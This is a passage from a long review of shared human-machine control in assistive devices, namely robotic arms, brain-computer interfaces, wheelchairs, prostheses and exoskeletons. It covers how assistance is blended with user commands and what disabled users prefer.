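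Twelve people played a game of landing a spacecraft between two flags that the program couldn't detect. With a tolerance of 0.6, each player landed successfully more often and crashed less often than when playing alone. With the program's help, they also succeeded more often than the program did by itself, but crashed more often than it did. They described the help as somewhat inconsistent and too aggressive in steadying the craft, which slowed the descent. The rule prevented crashes partly by overruling the players' deliberate choices.

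### Handing back control in unfamiliar situations

A controller that learns from its user can base its share of control on how familiar the situation is. *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey) uses three neural networks. The first summarises the user's recent inputs as a task, such as opening the fridge, and the second reproduces what the user did in that task before. The third learns to tell the user's recorded behaviour from artificially distorted versions of it, and its score sets the robot's share in a linear blend with the user's input. When the user does something new, the score should drop and the user should regain control. The system retrains between sessions with the new data added, so nobody has to list the goals in advance.

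Since SARI still blends linearly, the user can override it only while the familiarity score is low enough. Jonnavittula and colleagues worked out how bad a mistaken sense of familiarity can be. Suppose the robot is pulled towards an old goal g, the user steers towards a new goal g*, and both slow down as they approach their goals. The hand at position s comes to rest when

a·(g − s) + (1 − a)·(g* − s) = 0

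which puts it a·|g* − g| away from the new goal. With a robot's share of 0.6 and cups 20 centimetres apart, the hand settles 12 centimetres from the cup the user wants and 8 from the other. A user who keeps the stick fully over instead of easing off will do better than this.

The danger is greatest when the new goal is close to an old one, because reaching for either looks much the same. For example, a cup that someone has moved a few centimetres may be harder to reach than one across the table.

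Ten people tried SARI on a real robot arm. For goals that the robot already knew, SARI saved about as much effort as a program that used Bayes' rule with a fixed list of goals. But in a demonstration with a drawer that was not on the list, the fixed-list program mistook the user's goal for a nearby notepad, and the arm got stuck between the user's commands and the program's. After six practice sessions, SARI recognised the drawer task and helped to open the drawer.

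In a second study, another ten people dropped a lemon into a pan, poured soup and stirred. The team capped the robot's share of control at 0.6 so that users could "always steer" the robot. But if the user and the robot push in opposite directions at equal speed, the arm still moves the robot's way at 0.2 of that speed. On tasks the robot had not learned, SARI handed back control much better than CASA, the method from *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*. CASA's share stayed close to the cap even though it was designed to notice unfamiliar goals. The SARI team built the version of CASA they tested, so CASA's own developers might have got better results.

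Nine of the ten preferred SARI, but they rated the arm without assistance highest for returning control. A pilot test with one disabled user covered only tasks the robot had already learned, so it did not test whether SARI would let that person do something new. In simulations, performance declined as the robot learned more skills, because different skills can pass through similar positions.

### A switch that gives the user everything

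The simplest way to satisfy the override condition is to set the robot's share to zero whenever the user pushes. The takeover mode that Zhou and colleagues tested does this. Reddy and colleagues used the same approach in a test where four people flew a real quadrotor drone. Pressing a key set the tolerance to 1, so the drone did exactly what the person asked, and releasing all the keys set it to 0. The pilots had to land the drone on a pad with its camera facing an object that only they knew about. They typically turned the drone to face the object and then let the program fly it to the pad.

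This division suited the task because the pilots could supply the missing information and then let go. In the two-cup example, the arm may return to the wrong cup when the user lets go. A designer could keep the controller off until the user calls it back, or have it rule out the goal the user seems to have just rejected. The first option requires another command, and the second could rule out the right cup if the user was only steering around the sugar bowl.

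Switches have a poor reputation partly because many early systems used the controller's confidence to trigger them. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) says that such abrupt transitions can disorient users, and that later work has moved towards changing the robot's share of control gradually. A switch that only the user can trigger should be less surprising, because it follows the user's own push. But gradual change still has an advantage, because someone who wants to move the hand slightly left may not want to lose all the help at once.

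Taking over also takes effort. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) considers a machine that acts alone while a person supervises and can override it. It derives a threshold for when a human takeover is worthwhile, based on how inclined the person is to override. This threshold can help a machine decide when to offer control, but the override should work whether or not the threshold is met, because the designer's estimate of what is worthwhile may leave out how much the user cares about getting the left-hand cup.

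### Who should set the amount of help?

In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let users tune the blend of human and robot control. Three numbers set the robot's share: the confidence at which help began, the confidence at which it reached its maximum, and the maximum itself. The share rose linearly between the two confidence levels. Users said "more", "less", "a little more" or "a little less", and an operator adjusted the numbers.

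Saying the single word "more" can greatly increase the robot's share of control. Suppose help begins at a confidence of 0.2 and reaches a maximum share of 0.8 at a confidence of 0.6. At a confidence of 0.4, the robot's share is 0.4. Saying "more" lowers both confidence thresholds by 0.1 and raises the maximum share by 0.1, so help begins at 0.1 and reaches a share of 0.9 at 0.5. The robot's share at a confidence of 0.4 is then 0.68, and a user who could have turned the hand back no longer can. In this system, pushing against the robot also lowers its confidence, which may give the user some control back.

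Seventeen people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, tuned the system for two reaching tasks. In seven of the 34 rounds, the participant chose a setting that was slower than maximum assistance, which they had already tried. Some were evidently willing to give up speed for control. When they readjusted the settings for the second task, the injured participants on average asked for more help and the uninjured ones for less. A default based on able-bodied volunteers might therefore give disabled users too little help, although four people are too few to establish how much help such users want.

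Argall notes in *Information Extraction Under Communication Constraints with Assistive Robots* that a person may want different amounts of help between days or within one, depending on pain or fatigue. Participants in Gopinath and colleagues' study could change the settings only between tasks, and tuning took about ten minutes on average. An automatic method can adjust during a reach and requires no extra commands. Argall proposes tracking how often the user sends commands and how well those commands agree with the controller's. Other automatic methods respond to the force on the robot, nearby obstacles or the user's experience.

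These signals are ambiguous. Someone who sends fewer commands may be tired, satisfied or resigned, and only the tired person clearly needs more help. Gopinath and colleagues compared the users' settings with fixed levels of assistance, not with an automatic method, so their study can't show whether users or an automatic method would choose better settings. A designer can combine the two approaches by letting the program vary the help up to a limit that the user sets. The user should then practise with the robot heading for the wrong object, because a limit that feels comfortable when the robot heads for the right one may be too high to let the user override a mistake.

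### When should the machine refuse?

There is a case for limiting the override, because not every push is intended or safe. A tremor shakes the stick, a spasm can hold it hard to one side, and a deliberate push can send the hand into something the user can't see. The study by Reddy and colleagues gives some idea of the benefit, though its simulated pilots only loosely resemble people with tremors or spasms. One pilot chose a random action 30% of the time, and its crash rate fell from 70% to 16% with the program's help. Another was slow to change actions, and its crash rate fell from 75% to 19%. Successful landings rose much less, from 15% to 24% and 29%, so most of the prevented crashes did not become landings in the right place.

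The best reply is that a controller can prevent harm without choosing the user's goal. Reddy and colleagues' program gives each action a single score that combines the risk of a crash with the chance of reaching the target. On a robot arm, a rule like this could block a push towards the left-hand cup for the same reason as a push into the table. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) describes a narrower approach, in which the controller replaces the user's command only if that command would lead to an unsafe state, and otherwise leaves the user in full control.

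Even a narrow guard can intervene when it shouldn't. A feeding arm has to come close to the user's face, and a camera may mistake a shadow for an obstacle. A guard that only blocks motion towards the supposed obstacle does less harm than one that substitutes its own motion, because the user can still back away.

Smoothing the user's commands reduces the effect of tremor but adds a delay. Gopinath and colleagues averaged the commands over 0.6 seconds before calculating the robot's confidence, so that small changes had little effect on it. If a designer smoothed the user's command to the motors in the same way, a user who reversed the stick would wait 0.3 seconds for the average to reach zero. In that time, a robot's hand moving at 20 centimetres a second could travel several centimetres in the wrong direction. Smoothing the goal estimate but not the override avoids this delay, though it lets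 more of the tremor reach the robot's hand.

A long spasm is harder to deal with, because on the joystick it can look exactly like a determined override. The user needs another signal, such as a separate button that makes the arm hold its position. Pressing it by accident only pauses the arm. But if the arm is already pressing against the user's chest, the user also needs a command that makes it back away.

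## What do disabled users gain and give up with robotic arms, brain interfaces and wheelchairs?

Most of the experiments described so far recruited able-bodied people, who could have picked up the cup by hand. People who need a robotic arm compare it with waiting for a caregiver or not getting the cup at all, so they may put up with a clumsy one. But an arm that does the whole task may take away one of the few things they do for themselves.

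A robotic arm can make new tasks possible even without automated assistance. *Clinical Activities*, from the Assistive Robotics Lab at UCF, describes a pilot study in which eight people with multiple sclerosis trained for six weeks on an arm that they controlled joint by joint from a keypad. Afterwards, seven could use a television remote with the arm, which none could do without it, and four could do all five test tasks. One person could do none of the tasks with the arm, despite being able to use a spoon and a cup without it. Controlling the arm took a lot of concentration, and left and right on the keypad swapped once an earlier joint had turned far enough.

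### A three-week trial of two ways to drive an arm

The same laboratory then tested how much of the arm's movement a computer should control. In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues report a trial with ten people who had spinal cord injuries at neck level. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. The manual group moved and turned the gripper one direction at a time. The automatic group clicked on an object in a camera image, and the robot determined the route and grip to reach and grasp it. In three weekly sessions of one to two hours, both groups fetched six everyday objects from a shelf at countertop height and another near the floor.

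The automatic mode saved effort, since people needed far fewer clicks on both shelves. Its effect on speed is less clear. Kim and Hazlett's team called it faster, but *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) found similar completion times by the end of the trial, because the manual group had improved a lot with practice. According to the Assistive Robotics Lab at UCF, the automatic mode was significantly faster only for objects near the floor, where manual users had trouble lining up the gripper, which often hid the object from view. All these comparisons are less reliable than they look. The reported test statistic for clicks is larger than ten observations could produce, so the researchers must have counted individual attempts, and a few unusually skilled people could have had a large influence.

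Automatic control saved effort but did not make people noticeably more satisfied. On a questionnaire scored from −3 to 3, the manual group averaged 2.19 overall and the automatic group 2.00. The manual group scored higher on competence and adaptability, and the automatic group on self-esteem. The overall gap of 0.19 is small compared with the automatic group's standard deviation of 0.67, so it is weak evidence that manual control made people more satisfied. In exit interviews, participants said they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but liked being in charge when they drove it themselves.

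In the automatic group, needing more clicks was strongly correlated with lower satisfaction (−0.90), but in the manual group the correlation was weak (−0.30). Kim and colleagues conclude that users tolerate their own poor performance better than a machine's. But click counts may not measure the same thing in both groups, because manual users click to steer, whereas extra clicks in the automatic mode may mean that the robot has missed.

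### How much help do people ask for?

The trial assigned each person one mode, so its scores can't show which mode people would choose. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024) asked 24 wheelchair users this directly after they had tried a Jaco arm at a trade fair. A program suggested directions of motion suited to the situation, and smart glasses displayed them as arrows. The user picked one and drove the arm along it with head movements, a joystick or large buttons. Everyone fetched a box from a shelf and put it in a basket.

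These users could decline a suggested motion but could not command one that the program had not suggested, and some asked for a manual option as well. Many were unsure what the arm would do if they followed an arrow, especially one that stood for a rotation or a curved path. They also wanted the system to show which object it was aiming for. People who had driven a robotic arm with an ordinary joystick found it hard to apply that experience because the directions kept changing.

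Participants most often chose 5 on a scale from 0 (fully manual control) to 10 (full automation), and nobody chose the highest levels. They wanted to stay independent of technical devices, though they agreed that some automation would be helpful or even essential. Their answers are partly guesses, because nobody tried full automation or fully manual control in the study, and 14 of the 24 had never used an assistive arm before.

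Eating with a manually controlled robotic arm can be very slow. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) tested a feeding robot with ten people who had impaired mobility. One of them had access to a Kinova arm without autonomous features, and said that picking up a single piece of fruit and bringing it to his mouth would take about 45 minutes. The feeding robot took a minute and a half on average.

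In the least automatic version of the feeding robot, the user chose the food, the angle at which the fork speared it, and the angle and timing of the fork's approach to the mouth. Three other versions each automated one of the last three choices, and the researchers also staged errors in them. Ratings did not differ significantly between versions, either among the ten participants or among eight other people with impairments who watched videos. This may be because automating one choice out of several hardly reduced the effort. An operator sat beside the robot, ready to stop it, so participants were rating their control over a robot that someone else was supervising.

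The six participants with the most limited movement gave significantly higher scores than the other four on the questions about control and effort. Their scores were higher across the versions, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found no significant interaction between impairment and level of automation, so the result doesn't show that people with severe impairments want more automation. The same six also found the robot more useful in general, and may simply have been keener on any robot that could feed them.

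Individual answers varied more than the averages. One participant with an injury at the very top of the spine wanted to give a single command and let the robot decide everything except its speed. Another preferred automation until something went wrong, and then wanted the robot to ask what to do next.

People can also feel in control without giving commands. *Control Without Control* (2026) reports that participants felt most in control of a feeding robot when it fitted in with the conversation and social norms. This feeling improves the meal, but it doesn't give the user a way to override the robot.

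### Reaching with brain signals

Some people who can't operate a joystick can use a brain-machine interface, which records brain activity and turns it into commands with a program called a decoder. Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, combined such an interface with automatic assistance for two people with tetraplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs), who both had electrodes implanted in their brains. The decoder produced commands for the speed of the robot's hand in three directions and the speed at which its fingers opened or closed.

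The assistance used the hand's position and a camera. It matched what the camera saw against a library of shapes, for which the researchers had chosen stable grips in advance. An imaginary cone, 25 centimetres long, widened outwards from each grip position. Once the user steered the hand into a cone, the program inferred that they wanted that object and began to blend its commands with theirs:

user's share = 1 / (1 + exp(6.9 − 11.6·D))

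Here D is the remaining distance to the grip position, measured along the cone and divided by its length.

| Distance left | User's share |
|---|---|
| 25 cm | 99% |
| 15 cm | 51% |
| 10 cm | 9% |
| 5 cm | 1% |
| 0 cm | 0.1% |

If the user and the robot command equal speeds, the user can back straight out only while the hand is about 15 centimetres or more from the grip position. At 10 centimetres, the user has to command nearly ten times the robot's speed to back out. Leaving the cone at any point restores the user's full control. In a recorded attempt, one participant steered away from the wrong object after the program had selected it. At the grip position, the robot holds the hand almost completely still, but the fingers close only when the user commands it. A user who notices the mistake that late can choose not to grip, though the easiest way to regain control of the hand may be to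 pick up the wrong object and put it down again.

Both participants were much better at moving cubes across a table with the assistance. A 54-year-old woman succeeded in 78% of attempts with it and 22% without it. A 28-year-old man succeeded in 46% with it and none without it. His electrodes were in a brain area that processes sensation, which probably made his signals harder to use. The researchers didn't tell the participants when the assistance was on, but both noticed it and rated those attempts as much easier. Neither complained that it interfered with what they were trying to do.

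The man also had to lift one of two cubes 10 centimetres apart, and the program was not told which one he wanted. He succeeded in 22 of 24 attempts with assistance and 11 of 24 without, and his typical time for a success fell from 26.3 to 8.3 seconds. Most of this gain came from better gripping. He lifted the wrong cube only once, with assistance. Without assistance, he often knocked the right cube out of reach or ran out of time.

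The program treats a hand near a cube as an attempt to grip it. It keeps the fingers open until the hand is in position, even if the user commands them to close, so the user can't push a cube aside with a closed fist. After the grip, it filters out brief commands to let go. This prevents accidental drops, but a user who wants to put the cube down somewhere unplanned has to keep up the command for longer. Downey and colleagues suggest a switch to let users turn off the assistance for tasks such as pushing.

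### A copilot for an electrode cap

Implanted electrodes require brain surgery. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Johannes Lee and colleagues instead used a cap of scalp electrodes, which picks up much less reliable signals. Three of the four people who completed the experiments had no motor impairments. The fourth, a man paralysed from the waist down, steered by trying to move his legs.

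In one task, participants used a brain interface to move a cursor to one of eight targets in a circle and hold it there for half a second. An AI copilot, a neural network with a memory of earlier moments, was trained by reinforcement learning to infer the target from the decoded brain signals and help guide the cursor. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* reports that the paralysed man's performance rose 3.9 times with the copilot. A copilot trained to steer towards targets might hinder someone who wants to stop the cursor in an empty part of the screen, but the task never required participants to do this.

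In the other task, they steered a robotic arm over a table with four blocks and four crosses. This copilot used the position of the robot's hand and a camera image, in which a vision program located the blocks and crosses. The arm automatically picked up or put down a block whenever the hand came within 2.54 centimetres of an available block or cross. The paralysed man completed 10 of 32 single-block attempts with the copilot and none of 32 without it. The other three people together completed 63 of 80 with it and 25 of 80 without it. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the paralysed man moved all four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not finish without it.

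The distance rule is easy to predict but accommodates few unusual goals. A user who only wants to pass over a block will pick it up anyway, and one who wants to put a block on a bare part of the table gets no help. A user can retrieve a block from the wrong cross, but the next automatic action can't start for at least five seconds.

In four early trials with the paralysed man, the copilot also inferred his intentions from which way he was moving, and acted only if the nearby block or cross was the best match. This added check meant that the program could fail to act when he wanted it to. Twice it did not put a block down on a cross that the hand had reached, which delayed him by 18.4 and 10.7 seconds. It also picked up the wrong block once.

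One man's success with the cap is weak evidence that it would work for other paralysed people. Lee and colleagues tried it on two more people with paralysed legs, but dropped them after a day because their attempted leg movements did not produce clear enough signals. The man who stayed is also an atypical candidate, since people paralysed from the waist down can usually operate a joystick by hand.

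When signals are noisy, giving people more to command can make them feel less in control. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) had thirty non-disabled adults direct robots in a simulated kitchen with eye movements and brain signals. The least automated version, in which users steered the robot around the room and chose each action, was rated worst for sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens. Each extra command created another chance of a decoding error. Users generally preferred full automation, although it offered only meals that the designers had defined in advance. They could cancel an action by clenching their jaw, but only before the robot started it.

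### Wheelchairs that filter the steering

A wheelchair with shared control moves its user's whole body, so a wrong turn can injure them and an overcautious program can leave them stranded. *Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving* (Vanacker, Millán and colleagues, 2007) describes a way to combine the driver's commands with a program's. Twice a second, a decoder used signals from an electrode cap to estimate how likely it was that the driver wanted to go left, forward or right. The program used a laser scanner to find openings wide enough for the chair, and estimated how plausible each direction was for someone who wanted to keep moving smoothly. It then multiplied the two probabilities for each direction, rather than averaging the two commands, and followed the direction with the highest result.

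Suppose the chair reaches a junction with openings ahead and to the left, and a wall on the right:

| Direction | From brain signals | From surroundings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Forward | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Right | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The chair turns left. If the decoder had misread the driver's intention, the filter has prevented a collision. But if the driver wanted to turn towards a light switch on the wall, even a perfectly clear signal would fail, because the filter multiplies it by zero. Under averaging, a strong enough signal could still turn the chair towards the switch. Vanacker and colleagues rejected averaging because the decoder sometimes assigned high confidence to the wrong command.

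Two non-disabled people drove a simulated chair over five days. The filter made the chair follow their intentions more often when the decoder worked badly, but sometimes made things worse when the decoder worked very well. The same may be true of a joystick, in which case the filter would suit people who steer poorly but annoy those who steer well.

A second safeguard, obstacle avoidance, took over when the chair came too close to a wall. It also kept the chair safe during breaks, which drivers needed because concentrating tired them. Calling out "stop" paused the decoder but not the chair, which could keep rolling for up to ten seconds, or ten metres at its top speed of a metre a second. A real driver would need another command that stops the chair at once.

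Vanacker and colleagues give some reasons why disabled drivers might accept help. Some can't steer finely enough to get through a doorway or up to a table. Someone with multiple sclerosis may struggle to press the right button in a row of assistance modes, so a chair that changes modes by itself might suit them better. But they might reject that chair if it changed modes without their noticing or stopped them from approaching a wall. The experiment can't show how wheelchair users would weigh these benefits and drawbacks, because neither driver needed a wheelchair.

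### Do users prefer control to efficiency?

A common summary of this research is that disabled users would rather be in control than be fast. The best support for this comes from people who tried both and chose the slower option. They include the experienced user with quadriplegia in the study by Zhou and colleagues, who ranked manual control first, and some of the people who tuned the assistance in the study by Gopinath and colleagues. The three-week trial supports only the weaker claim that saving people effort doesn't guarantee they will be more satisfied.

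The summary also treats control and efficiency as opposites, which makes sense only for people who can do the task alone. The man in Downey and colleagues' study fully controlled the hand's movement when unassisted, but he never managed to move a cube across the table that way. Assistance gave him more control over the cube, although he had less over the hand. The injured participants in Gopinath and colleagues' study came to want more help, unlike the uninjured ones. Severity of impairment probably matters, but the groups were very small, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' ratings don't show that it changes how much automation people want.

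Assistance is more worthwhile on difficult tasks. Automatic control saved time for objects near the floor, but not for those at countertop height. In *Assistive Robotic Manipulation Performance Evaluation between Manual and Semi-Autonomous Control*, Ka, Chung and colleagues found a similar pattern with five non-disabled people. The robotic arm stopped near an object and offered to finish the task, and the user could accept by voice or tell it to do nothing. This semi-autonomous control was significantly faster than manual control for turning a knob or grasping a bottle, but apparently slower for flipping a light switch. Preferences may also depend on difficulty. In the study by Javdani and colleagues, people ranked the stronger assistance higher on the harder task, even though they felt less in control.

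Tests with non-disabled volunteers can show whether a controller works, but they are a poor guide to what disabled people will want from it. The volunteers in Douglas and colleagues' study favoured full automation, while none of the wheelchair users that Goldau and colleagues interviewed chose the highest levels of automation. The robots, tasks and controls also differed between the studies, so disability may not explain the contrast. Still, volunteers give up nothing by letting a robot take over when both the robot and the meal it serves are simulated.

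Disabled users can mean different things by independence. One participant in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, who wanted to give one command and leave nearly everything else to the robot, also said, "Every little thing that I can do on my own is very important". Eating "on my own" seems to have meant eating without a caregiver's help, which an automatic robot made possible. The wheelchair users at the trade fair wanted independence from technical devices as well. A questionnaire that covers only "control" could give both kinds of user the same score.

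Preferences may also change as people get used to a device, and most of these studies lasted only hours. A few feeding robots have been tested in homes. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), a man used a head tracker to feed himself yogurt at home. The University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) reports that another man, who was also a co-author of the research, ate ten meals at home with a robot over five days. Much longer trials are possible. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that a man with paralysis used an implanted interface at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He used it to communicate and control a computer, so his experience can't show whether people would still want to steer a robotic arm themselves after eating with one for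 two years.

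## What do prostheses and exoskeletons show?

A prosthesis or an exoskeleton moves as part of the user's body, unlike a wheelchair-mounted arm, which moves in front of the user. In *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics*, Tucker, Olivier and colleagues (2015) explain that a prosthesis replaces a missing limb, while an exoskeleton usually works alongside a limb that is still there. Someone in an exoskeleton can therefore override its motors by pushing against them, if their muscles are strong enough. Someone with a prosthetic knee has no muscles across that joint, so they can influence it only through the controller or by shifting their weight.

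Wearers feel the machine push or pull without looking at it, but they have very little time to respond. In an experiment described in *Locomotor adaptation to a powered ankle-foot orthosis depends on control method* (Cain, Gordon and Ferris, 2007), a full stride, from one landing of a foot to its next, took about 1.25 seconds. If a wearer needs half a second to notice a mistake and respond, 40% of the stride is already over. A knee that bends at the wrong moment can cause a fall sooner than that, so most useful corrections have to come from reflex or habit.

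The wearer's body also changes the effect of the machine's force. Cain and colleagues mention earlier work in which a powered ankle brace added torque, or turning force, and walkers supplied less of their own, so the total stayed about the same. *Neuromechanical Adaptation to Walking With Electromechanical Ankle Exoskeletons Under Proportional Myoelectric Control* (Hybart and Ferris, 2023) compared an exoskeleton's own sensors with motion-capture cameras. The two measurements of the ankle's range of movement differed by 12 degrees on average, because the device's hinge did not line up with the joint and because soft tissue compressed under load. A controller that relies on such sensors therefore receives inaccurate measurements of the leg's movement.

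### One step through a state machine

Most controllers for leg exoskeletons are state machines, according to Hybart and Ferris. A state machine divides walking into a few phases, each with its own target and a condition for moving on to the next. Vianello, Lhoste and colleagues used one with four phases to collect training data for *Deep-Learning Control of Lower-Limb Exoskeletons via simplified Therapist Input* (2024). In each phase, a virtual spring pulled the joints towards a chosen angle, and a remote control switched between settings for level ground, ramps and stairs.

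A simple state machine for a prosthetic knee might look like this, with made-up numbers and 0° for a straight leg:

| Phase | Target knee angle | Condition for leaving the phase |
|---|---|---|
| Early stance | 15° | Weight moves onto the front of the foot |
| Late stance | 5° | Load on the foot falls below 5% of body weight |
| Early swing | 60° | Knee bends past 55° |
| Late swing | 5° | Load on the foot rises above 10% of body weight |

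The motor imitates a spring with some friction:

torque = K·(target angle − actual angle) − D·(speed of the joint)

K is the spring's stiffness, and D sets how strongly it resists fast movement. When the heel lands, the load passes 10% of body weight, and the knee bends slightly to cushion the impact. As the weight rolls forward, the target angle falls to 5° and the leg straightens. When the foot leaves the ground, the target jumps to 60° so the toes clear the floor. If K is 60 newton-metres per radian, the motor starts bending the knee with a torque of about 58 newton-metres, roughly what a 6-kilogram weight exerts at the end of a metre-long bar. Once the knee has bent past 55°, the leg straightens again for landing.

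Suppose the wearer stops in a kitchen with the prosthetic leg behind them and leans on the other leg to reach for a cup. The load on the prosthetic foot briefly falls to 4%. The state machine treats this as the start of a swing and begins to bend the knee. When the wearer puts their weight back on the leg, the knee keeps folding under them, because the state machine leaves early swing only once the knee bends past 55°. The wearer may already be falling by the time the controller tries to straighten the knee.

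A designer could add a rule that returns the knee to early stance if the load comes back during early swing. But if the toe scuffed a carpet during a real swing, this rule would straighten the knee when it should stay bent. The table makes both problems easy to find in advance, and a wearer who knows about the 5% threshold can learn to keep some weight on the foot. Knowing these things doesn't help much once the knee has started to fold. The state machine is also harder to follow than a decision tree with the same number of questions, because the same sensor readings can produce different motion depending on the current phase, which the wearer can't see.

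Designers can replace the fixed thresholds with a learned classifier, which recognises phases or activities from many sensor readings at once. Voß, Koelewijn and Beckerle (2024) report in *Intuitive and versatile bionic legs* that such classifiers misclassify a low single-digit percentage of cases. With one decision per step and a 2% error rate, someone who took 5,000 steps would experience 100 errors a day. Whether an error causes a stumble depends on its type and timing. But Voß and colleagues argue that everyday use needs near-perfect classification, and that wearers struggle to understand or compensate for errors when a complex program turns their muscle signals into motion.

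Even a perfect classifier can choose only among the activities it was built to recognize. *Walking Ankle Biomechanics of Individuals With Transtibial Amputations* (Stafford, Gonzalez and Ferris, 2024) gives the example of going up on the toes to reach a high shelf. A state machine built for walking has no phase for this movement, so the wearer has no way to command it.

### Letting a muscle set the force

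Proportional muscle-signal control does not use phases. Electrodes on the skin pick up a muscle's electrical activity. A program removes noise, smooths the signal and multiplies it by a fixed number called the gain, and the result sets how hard the device pushes. The wearer gets more help by tensing the muscle and less by relaxing it.

Cain and colleagues compared this method with a footswitch on the same ankle device. When filled with compressed air, an artificial muscle behind the calf pushed the front of the foot down. With the footswitch, the air muscle received full pressure whenever the ball of the foot pressed on the ground, and none otherwise. With muscle control, the pressure followed the activity of the soleus, a calf muscle. The researchers set the gain so that half of a person's normal peak soleus activity produced full pressure. Twelve healthy people, six with each method, walked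 on a treadmill for 30 minutes with the device powered and repeated this three days later.

Muscle control was more disruptive at first. In the first minute, the match between the ankle's movement and the person's normal pattern fell to 0.12 in the muscle-control group and 0.37 in the footswitch group, where 1 is a perfect match. By the second half of the second session, the muscle-control group was significantly closer to normal and used the soleus significantly less. Only this group reduced its calf activity below the level with the power off. In the footswitch group, the ankle moved against the device's push more.

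The footswitch follows the simpler rule, which anyone could learn before taking a step. But Cain and colleagues suggest that the nervous system can predict muscle control more easily. The brain sends the command that tenses the calf, so it can use that command to anticipate the device's push. It has no such command to help it predict when the footswitch will close. If they are right, a rule may be easy to state but hard for the nervous system to anticipate.

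The experiment can't confirm that explanation, because the two methods differed in more than their source of control. The footswitch was either fully on or fully off, whereas muscle control was graded. The researchers acknowledge that the footswitch may have produced too much torque, so one that produced less might have done better.

Muscle control gives wearers a natural override, since relaxing the muscle withdraws the help. But they can't use the muscle without getting help, and if the calf tenses for another reason, such as fright, the device will give an unwanted push. Voß and colleagues add that people with amputations differ in how well they control their remaining muscles and may unintentionally tense opposing muscles together, although they can improve with practice.

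More recent results with portable devices are mixed. Hybart and Ferris tested muscle control on a commercial ankle exoskeleton, the Dephy ExoBoot. After twelve healthy people had walked for 30 minutes, their soleus activity was on average 12% lower than without the device, but the difference was not significant, and individual changes ranged from a 37% reduction to a 35% increase. The exoskeleton supplied only 18% of the peak torque at the ankle, whereas the one in Cain and colleagues' experiment reached a peak of 47% of normal walking torque. Wearers can override a weak exoskeleton more easily because they can overpower it, but it also has less capacity to help them.

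Stafford and colleagues tested muscle control on a motorised ankle prosthesis with five people who had lost a leg below the knee. All five could walk unaided within 40 minutes of first using it. After about five hours of practice, their preference averaged 7.5 on a scale from 0 (their own unpowered prosthesis) to 10 (muscle control). Yet the powered ankle did not produce significantly more peak power in use, and the participants walked with about half the power it could deliver.

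People may have valued control of the ankle more than its strength. But the study did not include a powered ankle with a state machine, so they might have liked any powered ankle. They may also have chosen low power for reasons other than preference. The drive belt slipped with a jarring noise during training for four of the five, and some participants tired because they had hardly used the muscles since their amputation.

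### Torque curves tuned to the wearer

An exoskeleton can also apply the same torque curve on every stride. A common version has four adjustable numbers: the peak torque, the time of the peak, the build-up time and the fade time. For example, the torque might build up over 25% of the stride, peak at 15 newton-metres 53% of the way through, and fade over the next 10%. In a stride of 1.25 seconds, the push begins after 0.35 seconds, peaks at 0.66 and ends at 0.79.

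A wearer can get used to this push because it hardly changes from one stride to the next, but it can come at the wrong time when they change pace. If the controller times the push based on the length of previous strides, and the wearer slows down so that the next stride takes 1.5 seconds, the peak still comes at 0.66 seconds. That is only 44% of the way through the stride, so the device pushes the foot down too early. The wearer can resist with their own muscles but can't delay the push.

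The best settings differ between people. Human-in-the-loop optimisation searches for them by trying out settings while the person walks and measuring the results, often energy use, estimated from breathing. Voß and colleagues say that small changes in assistance can have large effects on energy use. Hybart and Ferris describe another group's study of the same ExoBoots, in which assistance curves that differed in onset, size and duration reduced energy use by 12.6% on average compared with walking without the boots. Hybart and Ferris's own muscle-controlled version pushed earlier and for longer than these curves, which they think may partly explain its disappointing results. A well-timed curve may therefore save more energy than a push that the wearer controls directly.

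Voß and colleagues point out that the search can also aim for comfort or preference instead of saving energy, with the wearer's own input as the measure. They want to use it to tune muscle-controlled leg prostheses, which nobody had yet tried. Of the four numbers, peak torque is the easiest for wearers to set themselves, because they can feel what it does and turn it down to zero. Build-up time is harder to judge, and changing it may alter how the best peak time feels.

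### A hand that finds the object

Mistakes by a prosthetic hand rarely cause a fall, but they often crush an object such as a cup. The University of Utah reports that nearly half of users abandon their prosthesis, often because it is hard to control and takes too much mental effort. A team there tried to reduce both problems by sharing control of each finger between the user and the machine. The details come from the reviewers' comments and the replies in the peer-review file of *Shared Human-Machine Control of an Intelligent Bionic Hand* (Trout and colleagues, 2025).

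The team fitted a commercial hand with fingertips that sense pressure and can detect a surface up to 1.5 millimetres away. Thirty-two electrodes on the forearm pick up the user's commands. A program learns to interpret these commands while the user tries to copy a series of finger movements. It then estimates the position the user wants for each finger. A small neural network uses the fingertip sensors to estimate how far each finger has to move to touch the object. The machine's target for each finger is the position where it first touches the object, with almost no force.

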